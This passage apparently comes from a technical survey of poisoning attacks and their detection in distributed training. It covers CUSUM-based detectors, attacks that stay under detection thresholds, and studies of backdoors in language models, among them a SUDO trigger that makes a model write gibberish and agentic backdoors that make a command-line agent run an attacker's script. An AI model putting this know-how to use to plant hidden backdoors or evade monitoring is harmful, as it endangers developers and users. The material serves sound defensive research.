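CUSUM also tolerates small errors in the honest mean better than a plain sum. The defender effectively subtracts r/2, or 0.05σ in this example, from every observation, so an error of 0.02σ does not accumulate without limit. The error still raises the false-alarm rate from one in 100,000 steps to about one in 21,000. The attacker can exploit the subtraction because the defender must choose r in advance. If the push is half as strong as expected, the total has no upward trend, and the average delay grows from 1,050 to about 3,900 steps.

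### CUSUM in federated learning

*Adversarial Client Detection via Non-parametric Subspace Monitoring* (Xie, Xian and colleagues, 2023) presents FedRR, a CUSUM detector that does not require knowing the distribution of honest updates. During an initial period without attacks, the server finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in the workers' updates. It then measures how much of each new update lies outside those directions and ranks the workers by that amount. If all workers are honest and have similar data, every ranking is equally likely, whatever the shape of the noise. The server converts the ranks into Gaussian scores and runs a CUSUM test for each worker. It can set the threshold before training by simulating random rankings.

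Xie, Xian and colleagues tested the method by training a network with 4.3 million parameters on handwritten digits, using five workers, one of which turned malicious after 50 rounds. Because training took so long, they allowed one false alarm every 30 rounds, a much higher rate than is usual in quality control.

| Attack by one of five workers | Average delay, FedRR | Average delay, ranking by length of whole update |
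|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels on 1 in 250 examples | 4.4–4.8 rounds | 7.9–8.1 rounds |
| Noise added to images | 4.6–5.1 rounds | 8.1–8.4 rounds |
| Noise added to model parameters | 4.1–4.4 rounds | 21–22 rounds |

Even a worker that ranked highest in every round would take three or four rounds to trigger the alarm, so the malicious worker must have ranked first most of the time. The experiment therefore did not test quiet attacks. FedRR would have difficulty detecting them because it reduces each update to its length before adding up the evidence, which discards the update's direction.

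### Other detectors that use history

*Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (Gupta, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes MUD-HoG, a method that keeps two records for each worker. The server uses an average over the last few rounds to find workers that reverse their gradients or add noise, and a sum over all rounds to find workers that pursue a common goal, such as making the model confuse two classes. It only has to store the recent gradients and one sum per worker. Gupta and colleagues report that MUD-HoG withstood up to 47.5 percent malicious workers and lost about 1 percent of accuracy, but they assume that malicious workers attack in every round. In *When Clients Are Orchestrated*, Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) report that a coordinated attack evaded MUD-HoG and cut accuracy on handwritten digits from 93 to 9 percent. They propose checking each update against a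 window of the same worker's past updates instead.

*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, B and V P, 2026) describes a simpler detector that uses the training loss each worker reports instead of its gradients. The server flags workers whose loss jumps or stops changing while still high, gives them less weight for a fixed number of rounds, and then restores their full weight if nothing else looks suspicious. With five workers, one of them malicious, and 20 rounds of training on handwritten digits, accuracy was 84 percent with the detector and 41 percent without it.

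This result is weak evidence about gradient poisoning. The malicious worker in the experiment falsified its reported loss, but plain averaging does not use reported losses, and the paper does not explain why falsifying them would reduce accuracy. A worker that sent poisoned gradients could still report a normal-looking loss.

### Workers that take turns, leave or rarely appear

All these methods work only if a worker's past behaviour predicts its present behaviour. Dorfman and colleagues studied workers that break this link by switching between honest and malicious behaviour. The table compares how many past steps several methods use. The last column ignores constants, so it shows only the order of magnitude.

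| Method | Length of memory in a run of T steps | For T = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li | T | 100,000 |
| SafeguardSGD | T^(5/8) | 1,300 |
| Worker momentum | √T | 320 |
| DynaBRO (Dorfman and colleagues) | log T | 12 |

A long memory makes worker momentum vulnerable to an attacker who switches between workers. At β = 0.99, a worker's momentum still contains 37 percent of a malicious contribution 100 steps after the worker becomes honest. If the attacker moves from one group of workers to another, the server soon receives contaminated momentums from more workers than are malicious at any one time. Dorfman and colleagues constructed an attack of this kind that defeats worker momentum, and the number of switches it needs grows only in proportion to √T.

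In their experiments on handwritten digits, 8 of 17 workers maliciously reversed their gradients, and a new random group of 8 took over at regular intervals. Momentum with β = 0.99 failed when the group changed every 100 steps, while β = 0.9 still worked well when it changed every 20. These results fit the rule of thumb that momentum averages over about 1/(1 − β) steps, which is 100 for β = 0.99 and 10 for β = 0.9.

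DynaBRO, the method that Dorfman and colleagues propose in the same paper, reduces the noise within each round, so it needs no record from earlier rounds. The server draws a random number J, which is 1 half of the time, 2 a quarter of the time, and so on. Workers compute gradients from batches of 1, 2^(J−1) and 2^J examples, and the server applies a robust rule to each batch size separately. It then calculates the update as

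result for 1 example + 2^J × (result for 2^J examples − result for 2^(J−1) examples)

Large values of J are rare but have large weights, and on average the differences add up to what the server would have obtained from the largest permitted batch. Malicious workers therefore have much less noise in which to hide a consistent push, although each worker computes only about 16 gradients per round on average in a run of 100,000 rounds. If a worker switches behaviour during a round, the difference between the two results may be implausibly large, and the server then uses only the result for one example. The convergence proof assumes bounded noise and tolerates a number of such rounds roughly proportional to √T.

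DynaBRO's accuracy remained stable however often the malicious group changed. In a second set of experiments, on CIFAR-10, each of 25 workers had a fixed chance per step of turning malicious for a fixed time. With a 1 percent chance and malicious periods of 10 steps, about 9 percent of workers were malicious on average, and momentum at β = 0.9 did slightly better than DynaBRO. When longer or more frequent malicious periods raised that average to about a third of workers, DynaBRO did much better. The experiments left out the check for implausible differences, so they do not show how well the check works.

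DynaBRO limits harm but does not identify the malicious workers, and they can make identification much slower by taking turns. Suppose ten malicious workers among 100 take turns, so only one pushes at any step. Together they do as much harm as one worker that pushes all the time, but each one's average shift is only a tenth as large. Testing a single worker at r = 0.1 then takes 216,500 steps instead of 2,165. CUSUM can catch a worker during its turn if the turn lasts well over 1,000 steps. But after a turn of 200 steps, the CUSUM total has typically risen by only about 1, below the threshold of 6.2, and it drifts back towards zero while the worker behaves honestly.

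An attacker who can register new identities does not have to take turns, because a worker can leave after 1,000 steps and return under another name with an empty record. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, perhaps with some form of identification, but that is hard to reconcile with open runs such as *Covenant-72B*. They also note that their impossibility result applies even to rules with memory if the set of malicious workers can change at every step.

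In large federations, honest participants also have short records. If a server selects 1,000 of a million phones in each round, a given phone takes part about once every 1,000 rounds, and collecting 2,165 of its updates would take more than two million rounds. The defender can pool the records of phones that share a software version, network or region, but a pool of mostly honest phones dilutes the shift. Neither pooling nor waiting can remove lasting differences between honest participants' data.

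## Estimating the damage of an attack too small to detect

A test with a 1 percent false-alarm rate catches 99 percent of attacks at D = 4.65, but only half at D = 2.33 and 5 percent at D = 0.68. An attacker can decide how much risk of detection to accept and make the attack as strong as the corresponding D allows. The defender can estimate the harm from an untargeted attack by comparing how far the attack moves the model with how far ordinary noise does.

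### Drift and the honest random walk

Suppose a server averages the gradients of n workers and updates the model with step size η. A fraction f of the workers push by δ in the same direction at every step, so the average shifts by fδ, and after T steps the attack has moved the parameters by ηTfδ. The noise in the average has a standard deviation of σ/√n and partly cancels over time. The random walk it causes has a standard deviation of ησ√(T/n), so

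drift ÷ random walk = f × r × √(nT)

If a defender pools the gradients of all fn malicious workers over T steps, then D = r√(fnT), and the ratio of drift to random walk is D√f. The table gives this ratio for f = 0.2 and a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The last column assumes a test on the total squared deviation in a model with a million parameters.

| Chance that the test detects the attack | Drift, if the defender knows the direction | Drift, if the defender does not |
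|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 standard deviations | 14 standard deviations |
| 50% | 1.0 | 26 |
| 99% | 2.1 | 36 |

These figures assume that the noise is independent and Gaussian, with the same σ for every worker at every step, and that the malicious workers add similar noise to their push. They also assume plain SGD with a constant step size, a constant push, and an honest gradient whose component along the push stays the same wherever the parameters move. Finally, they assume that the defender knows the honest mean, when the attack began and which workers to pool.

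The last assumption is especially generous. A defender who cannot tell which workers to pool can test the average of all workers. D is then the ratio of drift to random walk. An attack that this test detects 99 percent of the time causes a drift of 4.65 standard deviations instead of 2.1, or 81 instead of 36 if the direction is unknown.

In a run of 10,000 steps with 100 workers, noise of 0.5 and a step size of 0.01, the random walk has a standard deviation of 0.05. Twenty malicious workers who each push by about 0.005 per step move the parameter by 0.10, and the pooled test detects them 99 percent of the time. In a run four times as long, they would have to halve the push to keep the same D, but the total drift would still double. The drift an attacker can hide therefore grows with the square root of the number of steps.

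A square-root law also limits covert communication. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2013) proves that a sender who hides a message in Gaussian channel noise can reliably transmit only on the order of √N bits in N uses of the channel. The two laws have different causes, because the number of bits depends on the power of the signal, while drift depends on the amplitude of the push. A covert sender varies the signal according to a secret code, so its amplitude needs to fall only as N^(−1/4) to avoid detection. A constant push accumulates in the defender's sum, so its amplitude has to fall faster, as T^(−1/2).

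### How curvature limits the drift

On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature λ, the honest gradient grows by λ for every unit the parameters move from the minimum. If a fraction f of the workers steadily push by δ, the push therefore stops moving the parameters once they are fδ/λ from the minimum. In the one-parameter example, a tenth of the workers push by 0.1, which shifts the average by 0.01. If λ is 0.1, the lasting offset is 0.1. With a step size η of 0.01, the parameter covers 63 percent of that distance in about 1/(ηλ) = 1,000 steps.

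The fluctuation caused by honest noise also reaches an equilibrium, with a standard deviation of about σ√(η/(2λn)), or 0.011 for 100 workers. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training shrinks this fluctuation but leaves the offset caused by a steady push unchanged.

On such a loss, an attacker gains more by concentrating the push in the last few multiples of 1/(ηλ) steps than by pushing steadily, because the restoring force erases the effect of early pushes while the defender keeps the evidence of them. If the attacker chooses the best timing and the defender weights the evidence accordingly, the largest displacement for a given D is again D√f standard deviations of the honest fluctuation. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and also holds if the step size changes during the run.

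The extra loss is then D²f times the loss that noise already causes along the same direction, or 4.3 times for D = 4.65 and f = 0.2. In a model with a million equally noisy parameters, noise causes the same loss in a million directions, so the attack increases the total loss from noise by only about 4 parts per million. Even if the defender does not know the direction, a hidden attack adds roughly 0.13 percent. These figures apply to ordinary loss near a minimum under plain averaging, not to backdoors or to a push early in training that sends the model towards a different minimum.

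### The limit at a single step

A defender who looks at only one step, without records of past behaviour, can estimate the honest mean only to a limited accuracy, however many workers there are. Suppose a tenth of the workers are malicious, the honest noise is Gaussian, and the honest mean is one of two values 0.28σ apart. The two bell curves overlap so much that the malicious workers can hide the difference between them. If the lower mean is the true one, they send values where the upper curve is higher, and vice versa. The server receives the same distribution of values either way, so adding workers helps it measure that distribution more precisely but not tell which mean is true.

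The ambiguous distance Δ satisfies 2Φ(Δ/2σ) − 1 = f/(1 − f). Any rule the defender uses must give an estimate that is off by at least Δ/2, or 0.14σ, in one of the two cases. For a single parameter, the median achieves this limit. In a model with a million parameters, the same argument gives a length of 0.28σ for the whole shift, but a coordinate-wise median can be off by 0.14σ in every parameter at once, which makes the length of the total error 140σ.

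The limit is larger if the defender knows only that the variance is at most σ². Suppose 80 percent of the values are zero, 10 percent are 3.2σ and 10 percent are −3.2σ. Either group of extreme values could be malicious and the other honest but rare, so the two possible honest means are 0.71σ apart. For a malicious fraction f, the distance is at least 2σ√(f/(1 − 2f)), which is on the order of σ√f. With 10 malicious workers among 100, half the distance is 0.35σ, which equals the tightest error guarantee that Boudou and colleagues allow for that case. With 1 percent malicious workers, the distance is 0.20σ for bounded variance but only 0.025σ for Gaussian noise, so the shape of the noise matters most when there are few attackers.

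Recording which worker sent each gradient weakens the limit considerably. To create the Gaussian ambiguity, the malicious workers have to send values that lie on average 1.4σ from the honest mean. If the same ten of 100 workers do this at every step, testing each worker separately along a known direction detects a given malicious worker with 99 percent probability after about 19 steps. Averaging each worker's gradients over T steps also reduces the noise, so the ambiguous distance falls to 0.28σ/√T. This requires workers to keep their identities and honest workers to have the same mean gradient.

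### The variance-to-norm condition

An error of 0.14σ hardly matters when the true gradient is 10σ long, but it can reverse an update when the gradient is 0.1σ long. Many guarantees for robust aggregation rules therefore require the variance-to-norm ratio (noise relative to the true gradient) to stay below a limit.

*Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis, 2019) requires the ratio to be below (n − m)/(2m) for minimum-diameter averaging (MDA), which averages the set of n − m gradients with the smallest maximum distance between any two. For 18 workers, that limit is 8.5 if one is malicious and 1.3 if five are. Multi-Krum's limit is much lower, at about 0.08 for five malicious workers among 18.

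They also measured the ratio on an image-classification task over the first 100 steps of training, with batch sizes up to 256.

| Batch size per worker | MDA, 1 malicious worker | MDA, 5 malicious workers | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Condition met | Not met | Not met |
| 128 | Condition met | Not met | Not met |
| 256 | Condition met | Not met | Not met |

For 18 workers, these results put the ratio between 1.3 and 8.5 at a batch size of 32, and still above 1.3 at 256. Since noise falls with the square root of the batch size, lowering the ratio to 0.08 would take batches of more than 67,000 images, more than CIFAR-10's entire training set.

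The condition becomes harder to meet as the true gradient shrinks during training. For a worker with batch size b, the ratio of noise to true gradient equals √(noise scale/b). McCandlish and colleagues reported a noise scale of 400 early in CIFAR-10 training and an average of 30,000 for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure would give a ratio of 3.5 for batches of 32 and 1.25 for batches of 256, close to what El Mhamdi's team found. At the ImageNet average, MDA would need batches of nearly 18,000 images per worker to tolerate five malicious workers among 18.

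When the condition fails, the guarantee no longer holds, but training does not necessarily collapse. When El Mhamdi and colleagues applied "A Little Is Enough" to a run with 20 workers, the attack had a clear effect only when more than 20 percent of the workers were malicious. With eight malicious workers, accuracy fell from 67 percent to about 40 percent. Larger batches reduced the damage.

### "Fall of Empires"

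A robust rule usually guarantees that its output stays close to the honest average, but gradient descent also needs the output to point in roughly the right direction. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) describes attacks that exploit this gap. Malicious workers try to make the inner product of the aggregated gradient and the true gradient negative, so that each update tends to increase the loss.

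The median is vulnerable when honest values fall on both sides of zero. For example, suppose three honest workers report −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two malicious workers report −4 and −2. The honest mean is 0.1, but the median of all five values is −0.1. If honest workers outnumber malicious ones by just one, and every malicious value is below the honest values, the median equals the smallest honest value.

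According to their theorem, with 13 honest and 12 malicious workers, the attacker can reverse the expected update whenever the true gradient is below 0.29σ in every coordinate. The theorem is too broad as stated. Its conditions allow some very skewed noise under which honest values are never negative, and the median then cannot be negative because most workers are honest. With Gaussian noise, the attack is stronger than the theorem requires, because the smallest of 13 honest values lies on average 1.67σ below the mean.

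An attack on Krum must be subtler. The malicious workers all send the honest average multiplied by −ε, where ε is small enough for Krum to select one of these identical vectors.

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta tested both attacks on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and batches of 50, starting each attack after training had made some progress. They repeated each experiment ten times.

| Vector sent by malicious workers | Median, 12 malicious workers | Krum, 11 malicious workers |
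|---|---|---|
| Honest average × −10 | Failed | Resisted |
| Honest average × −0.1 | Failed | Failed |
| Zero | Stopped making progress | Not reported |
| Honest average × 10 | Resisted | Not reported |

The theorem for Krum does not cover this experiment, which had 14 honest workers. The theorem requires more than 52 at ε = 0.5 and more than 884 at ε = 0.1. Krum still failed, even at ε = 1, so it is weaker than the theorem's conditions suggest. However, the attackers controlled 44 to 48 percent of the workers, and the results do not show how a smaller group would have fared.

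With a plain average, an attacker can also exploit a small true gradient, but stopping progress requires fδ to match the gradient's length. In the one-parameter example, once the honest mean falls to 0.1, a tenth of the workers would have to shift their values by 1.0, or two standard deviations, and testing any one of them would take about six steps. If the honest mean falls to 0.01, a shift of 0.1 is enough, and testing one worker takes about 540 steps. The attack therefore becomes harder to detect as there is less progress left for it to prevent.

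### Error floors

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, calculated how close to a minimum robust training can get. They use a constant κ like that of Boudou and colleagues, but it multiplies the total variance of the honest vectors instead of the variance in their noisiest direction. Without momentum, the squared length of the true gradient stops falling at a level proportional to

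κ × (total noise variance + G²) ÷ (1 − κB²)

G and B measure how much the honest workers' mean gradients differ. G² is the part of the variation that remains at the minimum of the loss, and B² is the part that grows with the squared length of the true gradient. If honest workers have the same data, G and B are zero. In that case, with κ = 0.125, the smallest possible value for 10 malicious workers among 100, the floor corresponds to a variance-to-norm ratio of about 2.8, ignoring constants. Training can therefore approach the minimum of the loss only until noise overwhelms the gradient. The floor doubles at B² = 4, and the guarantee disappears at B² = 8.

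When each worker sends its momentum, the floor no longer depends on the noise variance but still includes G², because averaging over time cannot remove a lasting difference in a worker's data.

Ruan and colleagues also proved that these floors are tight by constructing an aggregation rule that makes the largest permitted error in a consistent direction at every step. No better analysis could therefore lower the floors for every rule with a given κ. However, they describe the worst rule that satisfies the definition, and the median or another rule may do better on a real model.

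In their experiments on handwritten digits, robust rules lost accuracy even without an attack. When 17 workers had similar data but computed each gradient from a single example, robust training without momentum performed much worse than plain averaging, but adding momentum nearly closed the gap. When the workers had very different data and used batches of 64, momentum made little difference, and both versions fell short of plain averaging. They then made four of the 17 workers malicious and trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Momentum helped against all three attacks tested, but a gap remained.

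### Attacks that stay within a distance limit

Some attacks search for the most harmful vector that a particular defence will accept. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) describes an attack that tries to move the combined model as far as possible against the direction it would have taken otherwise. According to *SoK* (2025), a benchmark study of poisoning in federated learning, the version that targets Krum estimates this direction from updates that the malicious workers compute honestly. The attack then adjusts the size of the change until Krum selects the false model, and adds more false models if the search fails.

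Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed two attacks in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021) that replace the specific defence with a general limit on distance. Both start from the average honest update and move away from it by a distance γ in a chosen direction, with γ as large as the limit allows. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (2021) gives the two limits:

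- **Min-Max:** the malicious vector may be no farther from any honest vector than the two most distant honest vectors are from each other.
- **Min-Sum:** the sum of its squared distances from the honest vectors may be no larger than the largest such sum for any honest vector.

If the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in all d parameters, both limits allow γ to be about σ√d, or one standard deviation in every parameter. Min-Max allows a larger γ when honest workers hold different data, because one unusual pair of workers sets its limit.

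When the attacker pushes directly against the honest gradient, the damage to a plain average depends on the variance-to-norm ratio v. The malicious vector is the honest average multiplied by 1 − v, so averaging over all workers leaves 1 − fv of the expected progress, where f is the fraction of workers that are malicious. If f is 20 percent, a ratio of 0.5 removes 10 percent of the progress, a ratio of 3.5 removes 70 percent, and a ratio above 5 reverses the update.

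This dependence may explain why results differ so much. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, Min-Max did much less harm under plain averaging than under Multi-Krum. *FedReview* (2024) reports that both attacks were ineffective in practical federated learning even without any defence, because the permitted distance was too small to cancel the honest updates. It notes that earlier studies usually tested the attacks on single gradients or on updates from only a few training steps. When participants train for many steps before sending an update, the noise partly averages out and the honest updates become long compared with the differences between them, which lowers v. The attacks are still common tests, and *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) includes both.

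A shift of length σ√d that passes a distance test may still be easy to find with an eigenvalue test, whose threshold can be far lower.

### How much poisoned data it takes

An attacker who supplies only data needs examples whose gradients keep the model at the target parameters. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) defines ε as the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. The model can settle at the target only if the average clean gradient there plus ε times the average poisoned gradient equals zero. At ε = 3 percent, the average poisoned gradient must therefore be about 33 times as long as the average clean one.

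Whether such examples exist depends on the loss. In least-squares regression, an attacker who can use unlimited values can produce a gradient of any length and direction with one example, so any ε above zero is enough. In logistic regression, the inner product of the target parameters and an example's negative gradient, which measures how strongly the example pushes the parameters outward along the target's direction, can't exceed about 0.28. If the clean data push inward with a strength of 0.14, the attacker needs at least one poisoned example for every two clean ones. Lu and colleagues call this minimum ratio τ.

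They altered the parameters of trained image classifiers directly to create harmful targets, then searched for poisoned images that would lead a newly trained model to those parameters. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

| Model and data | ε = 3% | ε = 10% | ε = 100% | Loss at the target itself | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 70.9 | 115% |
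| Convolutional network, MNIST | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 24.8 | 98% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 21.7 | 129% |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 | 24.8 | 108% |

An attacker below the threshold τ cannot reach the exact target but can still do harm. At 3 percent poison, far below τ, both ResNets lost more than half as much accuracy as they did at the target. The values of τ for classifiers with more than two classes are estimates, because Lu and colleagues proved a minimum for ten classes that is about four times lower.

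Making the poison less conspicuous reduced its effect. At ε = 3 percent, the convolutional network on MNIST lost 9.6 points when poisoned images could contain any values, but 5.9 when their values had to stay within the range of the clean data. With Sever, a filter that removes examples with unusual gradients, these losses fell to 5.6 and 4.4 points. The restriction reduced the damage by about 40 percent without a defence, but by only about 20 percent with Sever.

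### Trade-off curves for regression

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, varied the balance between strength and stealth continuously. Their attacker maximises

α × prediction error − (1 − α) × detection risk

after scaling the two terms to comparable sizes. At α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and at α = 0.1 mostly about stealth. The risk term is lowest when the poisoned points lie on a line one typical prediction error above or below the clean regression line. It represents the attacker's own guess about what looks suspicious, so the resulting curves do not give a measured probability of detection.

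The attacker knew the training data and the model but not the defence. The attacks targeted linear regression on four datasets (loan interest rates, heart disease, house prices and household energy use) and neural networks on the first two. Without a defence, lowering α, which makes the attack stealthier, reduced the damage to linear regression. With a defence, stealthier attacks often did more damage. Against the most aggressive attacks, some defences helped only when less than about 15 percent of the data was poisoned and made predictions worse above that. At α = 0.1, most defences increased the error compared with using no defence, because they discarded honest points and kept poisoned ones.

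Carnerero-Cano and colleagues proposed BayesClean, a defence that rejects points according to the model's uncertainty about its predictions. It outperformed most other defences, including against stealthy attacks, when more than 20 to 30 percent of the data was poisoned, but neural networks remained harder to protect.

The team argues that attackers may prefer to make smaller changes to more points, for example when many sensors share the same vulnerability. For gradients, doubling the poisoned share p while halving the per-example difference Δ leaves the mean shift pΔ unchanged. Each poisoned example then stands out half as much, so a filter that inspects single examples becomes less effective. A test on the average gradient keeps the same power if the defender has a clean reference to compare it with.

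## Backdoors, where damage does not follow the size of the shift

An attacker can plant a backdoor with a parameter shift that barely affects ordinary performance. Comparing the size of the shift with ordinary noise, as in the previous section, therefore does not measure the harm a backdoor can do.

### A weight that clean data never move

Suppose a linear classifier has one input feature that equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The gradient for that feature's weight is the prediction error multiplied by the feature, so every clean example contributes zero. Clean data therefore add no noise to this weight's gradient and never pull the weight back. If each poisoned example moves the weight by at most 0.05 and the backdoor requires a weight of 5, the attacker needs at least 100 poisoned examples, whether the dataset has ten thousand clean examples or ten million.

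A defender who knew the trigger would find this backdoor at once, because any non-zero gradient for that weight proves the trigger is in the data. If they watch the average gradient instead, the shift they see shrinks as the dataset grows, even though the backdoor stays equally strong. In a real network, though, the trigger shares parameters with ordinary inputs, so clean data add noise and can weaken the backdoor.

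Testing the finished model on ordinary inputs reveals little. If the model behaves correctly on 3,000 random inputs, the defender can be 95 percent confident only that it misbehaves on fewer than about one in 1,000 such inputs. That doesn't rule out a backdoor, and the attacker may need to use the trigger only once.

### 250 poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, which uses computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data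 and ran every configuration three times.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets), then 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is improbable. They compared the perplexity of the models' output on 300 test texts with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

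The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. It worked on the 13-billion-parameter models even though they had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the trigger began to produce gibberish in the two largest sizes after the model had trained on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents.

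A second set of experiments used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, across poisoning rates from 0.1 to 5 percent. The model needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that learning a backdoor takes a certain number of separate gradient steps. If so, an attacker can spread poisoned examples across many batches without needing more of them, which also makes each batch look more normal.

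The pattern held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. After 50 to 90 poisoned examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo made the language switch in over 80 percent of triggered cases, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. Cutting the learning rate 16-fold, however, raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

The study covers simple behaviours and models of at most 13 billion parameters. It gives some evidence that later training can remove a backdoor. Further clean pretraining slowly weakened the language switch in Pythia, and fine-tuning on German questions with English answers reduced it almost to zero. However, the fine-tuning data directly contradicted the backdoor, and a developer who does not know what the backdoor does cannot choose such data deliberately.

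### The shift in an average batch

With N poisoned documents among M, the shift pΔ in an average batch is (N/M) × Δ. Over one pass through the data, a test along a known direction reaches

D = (N/√M) × Δ/s

where Δ/s is the difference between poisoned and clean documents in units of single-document noise. With N fixed, D falls with the square root of the size of the corpus. The table applies this to 250 poisoned documents, assuming batches of 1,024 documents and clean documents as long as the poisoned ones, which averaged 1,680 tokens.

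| Model size | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | One poisoned document per | Δ/s needed for D = 4.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 28 batches | 50 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 93 batches | 91 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 326 batches | 170 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 605 batches | 231 |

For the largest model, more than 99.8 percent of batches contain no poison. A test on average gradients would detect the attack reliably only if each poisoned document's gradient lay at least 231 standard deviations from the clean mean.

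A defender who knows the direction does far better by inspecting documents one at a time. Suppose each poisoned document differs from the clean average by seven standard deviations along that direction. The average over the whole run then has a D of only 0.14, but a threshold at 4.7 standard deviations would flag about 247 of the 250 poisoned documents and about 200 of the 155 million clean ones. The figure of 200 assumes Gaussian noise, and with the heavier tails that some language-model measurements suggest, the clean documents above the threshold could vastly outnumber the poisoned ones.

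A defender may not need gradients to find the poisoned documents in this study, since their long runs of random tokens look unlike almost any other text. Poison written in ordinary prose is harder to find.

### Poison in ordinary prose

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which an agent that operates a computer's command line downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, poisoning at most 0.1 percent of it. They then turned the models into agents through fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, using only clean data.

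One version of the poison imitated conversations in which the agent obeys the trigger. The other described the link between trigger and command in ordinary documents, such as a note on a software change. When the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", the document version led the 4-billion-parameter agent to issue the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of test prompts, compared with 3.2 percent for the imitated conversations. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols hidden in material the agent reads, the attack succeeded on 10.5 percent. File paths of this kind can occur naturally on a victim's machine, so the attacker does not have to deliver the trigger.

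Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never issued the command, and they averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for clean models. Clean training did not remove the backdoor, but it included no examples that contradicted the poisoned rule, unlike the fine-tuning that erased Pythia's language switch.

The attack weakened sharply with less poison. In a single run at 0.0005 percent poison, or 2,500 documents, the rare string succeeded on 1.4 percent of prompts, compared with 20 percent in the matching run at 0.1 percent. Those 2,500 documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the models of Souly and colleagues, so an amount of poison that is enough for gibberish gives only a weak backdoor of this kind. Hu and colleagues used a corpus of 100 billion tokens in every run, so their experiments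 cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the corpus.

They also found that larger models were more vulnerable. The file-path trigger's success rate rose with model size from 13.1 to 51.9 to 92.7 percent. Every model was trained on the same amount of text, so the smallest had about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest 25. Souly and colleagues held that ratio fixed in their main comparison, so the two results on model size are not directly comparable. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), which includes experiments with gibberish and language-switching poison, also reports that sensitivity depends on model size and on how far training has progressed.

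The higher dose is also easier to detect in principle. At 0.1 percent, the corpus contained about 500,000 poisoned documents of 200 tokens each. If each differed from clean text of the same length by one standard deviation along a known direction, D would be about 22, compared with 0.11 for 2,500 documents. But a defender who did not know the direction and tested the total squared deviation over 4 billion equally noisy parameters would get a D of only 0.006 at the higher dose.

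An attacker must also get the documents into the training corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment posted on a web page has a 0.13 percent chance of ending up in the final training data. At that rate, placing 250 documents takes about 190,000 attempts. The paper gives a range of 100,000 to a million pages and describes this as feasible with automated commenting.

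### Ordinary images with a targeted gradient

An attacker can also push a model towards a specific error without showing it the trigger or a false label. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes a security system that classifies images of luggage and an attacker who wants it to declare one particular bag safe. Adding a picture of the bag labelled "safe" would produce the gradient the attacker wants, but a human checking the data would notice the false label.

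The attacker instead takes correctly labelled pictures of safe luggage and alters their pixels slightly. In this method, called gradient matching, the attacker uses a trained copy of the model to adjust the pixels until the pictures' combined gradient points as nearly as possible in the same direction as the gradient of the falsely labelled bag. The match can be imperfect, because a small enough training step makes the false label more likely whenever the total gradient has a positive component in that direction.

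Geiping and colleagues caused a chosen error in ResNet-34 by altering 0.1 percent of the ImageNet training images, changing no pixel value by more than 8 levels. Finding the changes took about as much computation as one pass of training, while an earlier method needed the equivalent of nearly 8,900 passes. The attack is less reliable in some settings. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) reports that it succeeded in 35 of 100 trials with 1.1 percent of the CIFAR-10 images altered.

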